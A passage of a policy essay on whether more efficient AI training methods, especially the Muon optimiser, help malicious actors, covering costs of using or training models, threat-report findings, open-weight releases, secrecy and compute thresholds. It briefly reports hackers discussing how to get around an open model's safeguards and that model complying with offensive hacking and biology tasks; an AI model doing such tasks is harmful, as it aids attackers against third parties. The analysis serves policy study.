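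Training data may be even easier to improve. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find simply by training small models on different selections of text and keeping what works.

To raise the yearly improvement from threefold to sixfold through optimisers alone, AI systems would have to find better optimisers that double efficiency again every year. That would take about seven improvements of 10% each if their gains multiplied fully, or about eleven if they overlapped as past ones have. A capability three years away at the old rate would then arrive in less than two.

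## Whether malicious developers would train their own models

A better optimiser directly helps only people who train models, and most malicious people may never train one. A fraudster who wants help writing convincing messages can pay for a chatbot, use a stolen account or download a free model. If nearly all misuse works like this, the earlier calculations of how many malicious developers can afford a training run apply to very few people. The evidence largely supports this objection for criminals, but less so for hostile states and people who build small specialised models. Malicious people can also benefit indirectly when benign developers use cheaper training to build stronger models and give them away.

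### What each route costs

The simplest way to use an advanced model is through a company that hosts it. Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far various models could get in a simulated attack on a company's network. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Criminals may pay even less by using stolen access keys, for which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a thriving black market.

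GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are open-weight models, so anyone with enough hardware can also run them privately. V4-Pro is an 865-gigabyte download (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Nvidia's H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least eleven chips, which cost $22 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Running the model privately usually costs more than using a hosting company, which spreads this cost over many customers, but nobody else can monitor private use or close the account.

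For the other two routes, fine-tuning and training from scratch, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. An H800's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip per hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $225.

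Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter in use, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $66. This estimate leaves out failed attempts and the inefficiency of spreading such a large model over many chips, but even a hundred times that amount would be under $7,000.

Training from scratch is far more expensive. According to Live in the Future, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours and cost $5.58 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the computing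 for V3 cost $25 million to $58 million in total. A group that copied published methods might need fewer experiments, though Denain and Wu found only weak evidence that companies behind the frontier manage with fewer. The most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

| Route | Approximate cost | Direct saving from an optimiser that halves training compute |
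|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | $1 to $85 per 100 million tokens | None |
| Running V4-Pro privately | $22 an hour or more | None |
| Fine-tuning V4-Pro | $66 per 100 million tokens, plus failed attempts | At most $33 |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million for the final run | $2.8 million, plus part of the cost of experiments |

Muon might save nothing on fine-tuning, since it did slightly worse than AdamW when Moonshot fine-tuned a public model with both. Cheaper fine-tuning might still persuade a group that was almost indifferent between attacking and not attacking, as Chan and colleagues argue, but few groups can be so close to indifferent that $33 would change their decision.

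Training a model like V3 costs about 85,000 times as much as this example of fine-tuning. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, closing that gap would take about ten years, and by then there would be much better models to download. Price therefore seems unlikely ever to be a reason for a malicious group to train from scratch when it could adapt an existing model. Open-weight models already offer privacy and freedom from a provider's rules, so the main remaining reason would be to get an ability that no available model has.

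### What investigators have found

Threat reports from AI companies describe people using existing models far more often than building their own. Google wrote in February that malicious actors "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones such as its own Gemini. For example, the sellers of a service called Xanthorox advertised it on underground forums as a bespoke, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. They evidently thought customers wanted a custom model, but Google found that the service ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

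State-backed groups have also used existing models instead of training their own. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes malware from APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, that sends requests to open models on the website Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers experimenting with a collection of over 85,000 past software vulnerabilities that a model could consult while examining code. This gave the model specialist knowledge without changing its parameters, so the hackers did not need an optimiser.

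OpenAI's account of two influence operations in October 2026 shows how small a part the model can play. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors.

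The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors, and generate social media comments that few people read. OpenAI said that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Neither operation had an obvious need for a better model or for a model of its own.

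Another case suggests that having an audience, which a better optimiser would not provide, matters more than the quality of the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven posts with a single prompt. Different accounts then published six of them. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

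Governments expect most attackers to keep using existing models. In a 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, judged that only highly capable states had the money, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. It said most other groups would almost certainly use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Commenting on a 2026 statement by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, the law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise expected only capable states to fine-tune models or build dedicated ones for the most advanced operations.

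### What a company can't see

These findings are less conclusive than they look, because an AI company mainly sees misuse of its own service. A company that searches its own accounts won't find malicious groups that train their own models, whether there are no such groups or fifty. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is a large sample of people who misused Claude, but we can't use it to estimate how many others chose not to use Claude.

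A Chinese operation shows how easily a company can miss malicious work done on models it doesn't run. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned from such reports of a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models, OpenAI might never have found out.

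Investigators who look beyond one company's logs can see more. Google's judgement about custom models is fairly good evidence because it draws partly on underground forums, where people sell such tools. But a group that built a model for its own use would have no reason to advertise it. Even when investigators find an attack, they may not be able to tell which model was used. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. It recognised the style of AI-written code, including a made-up severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, but didn't say which model it was.

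Open-weight models make detection harder still. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes a hacking group, apparently acting in China's interests, that ran an open model on its victims' own cloud computers. This gave the group free computing and left less of a trail than a commercial service. Google reported only that the group ran a model, not that it trained one. If hackers did use stolen computing for training, a better optimiser would help them finish before the owner noticed.

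The lack of known cases is also stronger evidence against large training runs by criminal groups than against small ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, or nearly two months of continuous work. A criminal group would struggle to hide a run of that size from chip suppliers or a cloud company, so the absence of any known case is some evidence that it hasn't happened. But nobody would notice a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes about 14 hours on a rented machine with eight chips.

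### Who might train from scratch

Hostile states are the most likely to train their own large models. They have the money, and some have data that no company would include in a public model. But the Chinese operation shows that even a well-resourced state agency may be content with downloaded models. AISI found that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that continues, a state that trains its own frontier-level model gains only a few months over one that waits for a free download. Those months could matter in a conflict. A state willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on that lead would save a lot of money with a better optimiser, or get a stronger model for the same amount.

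Criminal groups seem much less likely to train large models. OpenAI investigated a romance-scam network in Cambodia that appeared to take in thousands of dollars a day, though it couldn't verify the figure. At $5,000 a day, the network would need three years of revenue to pay for V3's final training run, or a year and a half with an optimiser that doubled efficiency. The user linked to Rybar also drew up plans for covert political campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. If Rybar spent all of that on computing, it could buy about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The resulting model would be far worse than those it could download for free. Some criminal groups are richer than these two, but they can download the same models.

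The objection is weakest for small specialised models, because a malicious group can already afford to train one. AlphaFold, the protein-prediction model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. At the prices above, that costs about $225, or between $120 and $560 across the ranges that Denain and Wu use. If experiments add proportionally as much as they do at AI companies, the total is roughly $1,000 to $2,300. These estimates are rough because Denain and Wu's assumptions are for commercial AI companies' models, and training a protein model may use the chips less efficiently.

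An optimiser that halves the compute for such a run saves about $110. That amount would stop hardly anyone capable of building a dangerous biological model. The builder would still need suitable data, expertise and laboratory work. A better optimiser could let them train a larger model for the same money, but a larger model helps little if data is the limit. The comparisons of Muon with AdamW described earlier used language models, so the saving may be different for protein models.

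Training a specialised model with 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2 million, and a better optimiser might make that affordable for a small group. Better optimisers therefore probably pose the greatest direct danger for specialised models that cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. Money is hardly an obstacle to training cheaper models, and few malicious groups other than states could afford more expensive ones even at half the price.

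Even in biology, some people seek help from general models first. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes biological misuse as one of its seven areas of harm. But a language model that explains laboratory methods does a different job from a model that predicts proteins, so the people who ask Claude for help may not be the ones who would train a specialised model.

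### The indirect route

Cheaper training can also help malicious people who don't train their own models. If a benign company uses a better optimiser to build a stronger model on the same budget and publishes the weights, a malicious group can download and adapt them. Moonshot AI, for example, uses the Muon optimiser and publishes open weights.

Misuse of open-weight models is also a practical concern. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. After releasing a model's weights, the developer can't monitor users, ban them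 or withdraw the model. AISI therefore sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. That lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and is getting shorter.

Harm done with a released model should count less against the optimiser used to train it than against the decision to release it, because the release makes a far larger difference to a malicious group. An optimiser with a gain of 2 reduces the cost of V3's final run from $5.6 million to $2.8 million, whereas publishing the weights lets everyone else have the model without paying for training. The company that releases a model also knows much more than the optimiser's inventor. It can test the finished model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to publish the weights or keep the model behind a monitored service. The inventor has to decide whether to publish the optimiser before anyone knows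 which models people will train with it, and many of those models will be harmless or kept closed.

For a single optimiser, then, the main consideration is whether companies publish their models' weights. The optimiser still matters because it affects how many companies face that decision. Suppose ten companies can train a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing the weights within a year. The chance that at least one publishes them is 65%. If cheaper training raises the number of companies to twenty, the chance rises to 88%. But Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW may be only 10%, which in the earlier budget example would add about one company and raise the chance from 65% to 69%.

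Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Businesses like them because they are cheap and can be customised, and most corporate work doesn't need the best model. Cheaper training will therefore probably lead to more open models, even if each company makes its own choice about releasing them.

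How much time defenders lose depends on who already has the method. On the earlier estimate, an optimiser that doubles training efficiency brings each level of ability forward by about 3.3 months. If open and closed developers adopt it together, the gap between them stays about the same. If closed developers were already secretly using an equally good method, publication helps only the open developers, and the four to seven months that defenders have could shrink to between three weeks and just under four months. If the optimiser raised efficiency by only 10%, defenders would lose about two weeks.

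## Whether better training methods can be withheld or restricted

Publishing an optimiser leaves defenders with less time only if other developers would not soon have had an equally good one anyway. Muon is a useful test case because most of its known spread happened in public.

### How Muon spread

Muon came out of a contest. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had released simple code for training a small language model and challenged people to train it as efficiently as they could. Keller Jordan turned this into a race called the Modded NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips and compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text in the least time. In May 2024 the record was 45 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation.

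Jordan and his collaborators developed Muon to win this race and described it in a public blog post in December 2024. They never wrote a formal paper. Varun Srivastava, a programmer who competes as varunneal, quotes Jordan's explanation that good-looking results in a paper don't show whether an optimiser works. "I only trust speedruns," Jordan wrote. The NeurIPS checklist, which exempts optimisers, therefore never applied to the most successful new optimiser in years. Even a much stricter rule would not have covered Muon if conferences alone enforced it.

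Moonshot AI published its version of Muon for large models in February 2025, about two months after the blog post. Later that year, Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it to train GLM-4.5. In 2026, Z.ai used it again for GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for a new model.

By then NVIDIA had added Muon to Megatron Core, its open-source library for training large models, which required dividing the work among processors differently. AdamW updates each parameter separately, so each processor can handle an equal share of the parameters. Muon needs a whole matrix to orthogonalise it, so NVIDIA's software assigns whole layers to each processor. If a single matrix is split across several processors, they can either each collect the full matrix and repeat the same calculation, or divide the calculation and exchange results in every round. With this software, 256 chips training Kimi K2 did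 useful work only 2% more slowly with Muon than with AdamW.

Meanwhile, other people were improving the algorithm. Jordan's version uses the same three coefficients in every round of the Newton–Schulz iteration. Robert Gower of the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, looked for the best coefficients with David Persson and Noah Amsel. Their method, Polar Express, recalculates the coefficients for each round. Srivastava used it to set a new record in the race. Other contestants contributed faster code and better settings, and the record has fallen to 1.23 minutes.

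### Who gained first

The first people to benefit from Muon were enthusiasts and researchers with access to eight chips. Moonshot, a company with far less compute than the leading American companies, benefited next. The leading companies may have adopted Muon just as early, or may already have had something better, but they don't disclose which optimisers they use. Muon's creator, Keller Jordan, now works at OpenAI.

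In the publicly known cases, publishing better training methods helped developers behind the frontier at least as much as those at the frontier. None of the known early users was a malicious group, but several released their models' weights, which malicious people could then download.

The Simons Foundation reports that training one early OpenAI model once cost $43,000 and now costs $48 with Muon and Polar Express. That is a 900-fold reduction, but Muon needs about half of AdamW's compute at best, so nearly all of the saving must have come from cheaper chips, better data, faster software and other changes in method.

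### What one inventor's silence would have changed

Suppose Jordan and his collaborators had kept Muon to themselves. How much later would everyone else have had it?

Tuddenham, Prügel-Bennett and Hare had proposed Muon's main idea, orthogonalising gradients, in 2022, using an exact but slower calculation. Shampoo, which also treats parameters as matrices, is even older. Once Muon was public, several teams extended it in similar ways. The contest uses a variant called NorMuon, which takes smaller steps where the gradient is noisy, and Srivastava lists four other papers from 2025 that propose similar extensions. Programmers on at least two separate projects also implemented the same shortcut for Muon's matrix multiplications, which saves nearly half the work in some of them.

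This shows that people quickly duplicate improvements to a method they know is good. It's weaker evidence that somebody would soon have found Muon itself. The 2022 proposal was available for over two years without displacing AdamW, perhaps because researchers had learned to distrust new optimisers. Michael Crawshaw, who is joining the Flatiron Institute, describes a decade of failed challengers to Adam as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". The race provided the first good evidence that orthogonalising was worth the trouble. Without that public test, the idea might have gone unnoticed for several more years.

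Even a long silence would have bought only a limited delay, though. Let D be the number of months until somebody else publishes the method, and m the number of months of ordinary progress it is worth. Other developers can then reach any given capability late by at most

longest delay = the smaller of D and m

An optimiser that doubles training efficiency saves about 3.3 months for a developer whose compute and methods keep improving at recent rates. If Muon doubles efficiency and had been kept secret for two years, such a developer would have reached some capabilities up to 3.3 months later. Capabilities due after the two years would have arrived on time, because everyone would have had Muon by then. If Muon's true advantage over a well-tuned AdamW is only 10%, the longest delay would have been about two weeks.

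The formula leaves out later work that builds on the method. Developing Polar Express required knowing about the optimiser it improves, so withholding the optimiser would have delayed Polar Express too. For a small group with a fixed amount of compute, m is also larger, at 7.6 months for a doubling.

Withholding a method for even a few months could be valuable if defenders used the time to repair software or prepare for a new kind of attack. Far more people can apply an optimiser than could have invented it, which is why publication helps attackers in the "Goldilocks zone". An inventor who waits can still publish later, but can't take a method back once it is published. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and therefore ranks it among the hardest problems for governments that may later want to restrain AI.

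However, training methods are hard to keep secret because they take so few words to describe. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, and a company can watch for somebody copying a file that large. By contrast, the central idea of Muon is to orthogonalise the momentum matrix with five Newton–Schulz steps. An engineer can remember that, take it to a new employer and rebuild most of the algorithm in an afternoon.

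The details of a method, such as the changes Moonshot made for long training runs, are harder to leak than the basic idea. A leak of the basic idea therefore helps a skilled team much more than an inexperienced one. This somewhat reduces the concern about criminals, but not about states.

### How long companies keep their methods

Frontier companies already withhold most of what they know about training, mainly to stay ahead of competitors. Even summary figures are sensitive. Kaplan said that AI companies rarely share data like OpenAI's loss curve. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in saying roughly how much compute the company's models had used.

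Nobody has good data on how long such secrets last, because outsiders learn of a secret only when it gets out, but a few cases give a rough idea. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, without explaining the training method. DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method four months later. An academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2.

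In both cases, however, competitors could see from the finished product that a model reasoned before answering, or predicted proteins unusually well, and look for a way to do the same. A better optimiser is harder to notice, because customers can't tell from using a model whether it was trained with Muon or AdamW, and competitors may attribute its quality to better data or more chips. An optimiser could therefore stay secret for longer than these cases suggest.

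Some indirect evidence suggests that private advantages in training persist. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between companies, which would be hard to explain if every good method spread immediately. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If that's right, competitors haven't yet matched at least some of its methods, which might equally be optimisers or ways of choosing training text.

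Commercial secrecy does more to keep training methods from malicious groups than to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, because the company that keeps a method secret still uses it.

### Why efficiency erodes compute limits

Governments that want to regulate the most capable models often identify them by training compute, because they can count it before a model is finished. But each doubling of efficiency halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

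If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a limit that was right at the start must fall after t years to

new limit = old limit / gᵗ

to stop the same models. With threefold yearly improvement, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years.

McCandlish said that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that existing thresholds are already out of date. According to backslashN, he clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A figure for pretraining alone could have left out a large amount of later training.

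Anthropic supported a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but called it a starting point. McCandlish now says that relying on the threshold alone left a recent incident involving the website Hugging Face outside the rules. He expects progress at a given level of compute to speed up further as AI does more of the research. A METR researcher, in a personal comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency gains rather than more compute.

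The threshold of 10²⁵ that Anthropic now recommends would offset about two years of progress at threefold a year, or one year at tenfold, and would then have to fall again. Each reduction also covers more developers. By Kumar and Manning's count, about fifteen times as many models exceeded the lower threshold as the higher one in April 2025. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because its efficient models are the most likely to fall between the two thresholds.

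Lowering the threshold works only as long as somebody can observe the training. Barnett points out that inspectors can monitor large data centres, but as training takes less compute, developers may eventually be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. The table gives a rough estimate of how soon this could happen, assuming a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, chips like the H800 running at a quarter of their peak speed, and a developer willing to wait a year for training to finish.

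| Unmonitored chips | FLOP in a year | Years until the model fits, at threefold yearly progress | At tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.2 × 10²² | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 7.8 × 10²³ | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 | 1.1 |

An optimiser that doubled efficiency on top of this trend would bring each date forward by 7.6 months in the threefold column and 3.6 months in the tenfold column. Faster chips would also bring the dates forward.

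Plan A, a proposal for international coordination, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. BackslashN fears, based on McCandlish's figures, that if frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already.

That seems premature for clusters of a hundred chips, at least on the figures in the table. The table is also too pessimistic in assuming that the hidden developer trains as efficiently as Anthropic. Anthropic's methods are mostly private, so someone using published ones would presumably need more than 10²⁶ FLOP for the same model. If their methods were a third as efficient and efficiency tripled each year, they would need one more year before they could train it. Plan A's openness would remove that extra year. So a government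 relying on compute limits has a reason to want efficient methods kept private, even if it trusts every company that has them.

### Proposals to restrict the research itself

If better methods undermine compute limits, one response is to restrict work on better methods. Barnett describes a regime of this kind, based on a draft international agreement from 2025. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that would undermine these measures, such as "research increasing general-purpose AI capabilities or advancing distributed training". (Distributed training spreads one run over many separate clusters, each of which might be too small to attract attention.)

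The research restrictions Barnett discusses would almost certainly cover optimisers. Muon, for example, makes training cheaper for language models of every kind, so it increases general-purpose capabilities about as directly as any method could. An optimiser that helped only with a narrow task, such as predicting proteins, might be exempt, since Barnett would ideally target the restrictions narrowly. He doesn't try to settle their exact scope, but he thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

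Barnett wants governments to keep open the option of imposing the whole regime later, in case they decide that further development is too dangerous. Most of the regime concerns training because controlling finished models is much harder. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it.

American politicians have mostly proposed limits on AI systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also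 pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the prohibitions or tried to get around them could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The summary lists no restriction on research into algorithms. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the pause applies to the most advanced systems. Someone who invented an optimiser while training tiny models would therefore probably not break the law, but a company would break it by using that optimiser in a frontier run during the pause.

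Efficient training could still affect who falls under the ban, because of the words "can easily be modified". Suppose a model falls short of human ability, but $100 million of further training would close the gap. That modification would not be easy, but it might become so if better methods cut the cost to $100,000. The same model could then become illegal without anyone changing it. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

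The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, is much weaker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor and reports to an independent committee of its board. As Mascellino describes them, all four layers concern models and the controls around them, so none would stop a company from developing or publishing a better optimiser.

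The accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the text only vaguely mentions future laws or regulations. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that discussing perplexity could contribute to this work, though companies could still look for better optimisers under a limit on loss.

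### What inspectors would have to find

A ban on optimiser research would be unusually hard to enforce because the research is cheap. Inspectors look for big clusters, but a contestant in the speedrun needs only eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the original 45-minute run cost $12. It used about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one 20-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit. At the current record of 1.23 minutes, a run costs about 33 cents, so an inventor could try a thousand ideas for about $330.

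In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

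Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because a few changes, such as the switch to Transformers, account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, while many others hardly matter. Barnett also found that, among innovations needing significant compute, the amount needed doubled each year, so a cap might stop a larger share of innovations in future. New methods also need testing at scale. Researchers discovered that SOAP could fail on an 8-billion-parameter model only after testing it at that size. A limit on large experiments might therefore do little to stop people from inventing optimisers, but slow companies down in finding out which ones work at scale.

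If inspectors can't detect the research from the chips it uses, they have to monitor the researchers. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of researchers and regularly interview them about their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for verifying many kinds of agreement. It lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties.

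Barnett thinks it helps that relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, because a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might find it hard to hide their absence from public life. That may be true of frontier research as a whole, but Muon is a poor example, since Srivastava credits about ten named people with records in the race, some with no obvious connection to a frontier company. Researchers could also move to a country that refused to take part. Governments unwilling to let foreign inspectors into military data centres would probably not let them question scientists working on classified projects either.

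### Published research and academic freedom

Existing export law does little to help a government stop an optimiser from spreading. The US Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses, generally exclude technology and software already published without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on a public website counts as publishing it. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. There are exceptions, including for some encryption software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, has similar exclusions for technology in the public domain and basic scientific research.

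Jordan's blog post and code were therefore outside these controls from the day he made them public. A company's unpublished method may be covered, since the government can require a licence to send certain technologies to certain countries or users. This is rather odd for anyone worried about misuse, because a company could in principle need permission to show a secret optimiser to one foreign engineer but not to publish it for everyone.

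Congress could change the rules, but the courts might block the change. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that kept him from posting encryption programs on his website. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but accepted that national security could sometimes outweigh that protection. The government would have a much stronger argument for restricting a design that only helps people build a weapon than for restricting Muon, which most people use for lawful purposes.

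Even a government with the legal power to restrict this research would struggle to define it, because some of it is ordinary applied mathematics. Persson, who helped invent Polar Express, specialises in numerical linear algebra and hadn't realised he could contribute to machine learning until Gower approached him. He helped find the best polynomial for approximating part of a matrix, a kind of problem that people had studied for decades before anyone trained a language model.

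A rule that covered only self-described AI researchers would have missed him until he joined the project, while extending it to everyone working on matrix approximation would include much of applied mathematics, including work that engineers and physicists rely on. Regulators could instead ask whether the researcher intends to speed up AI training. That test would be easier to apply to Polar Express, whose inventors had that aim, but a mathematician could publish the same polynomials without mentioning AI, and someone else could then add them to Muon.
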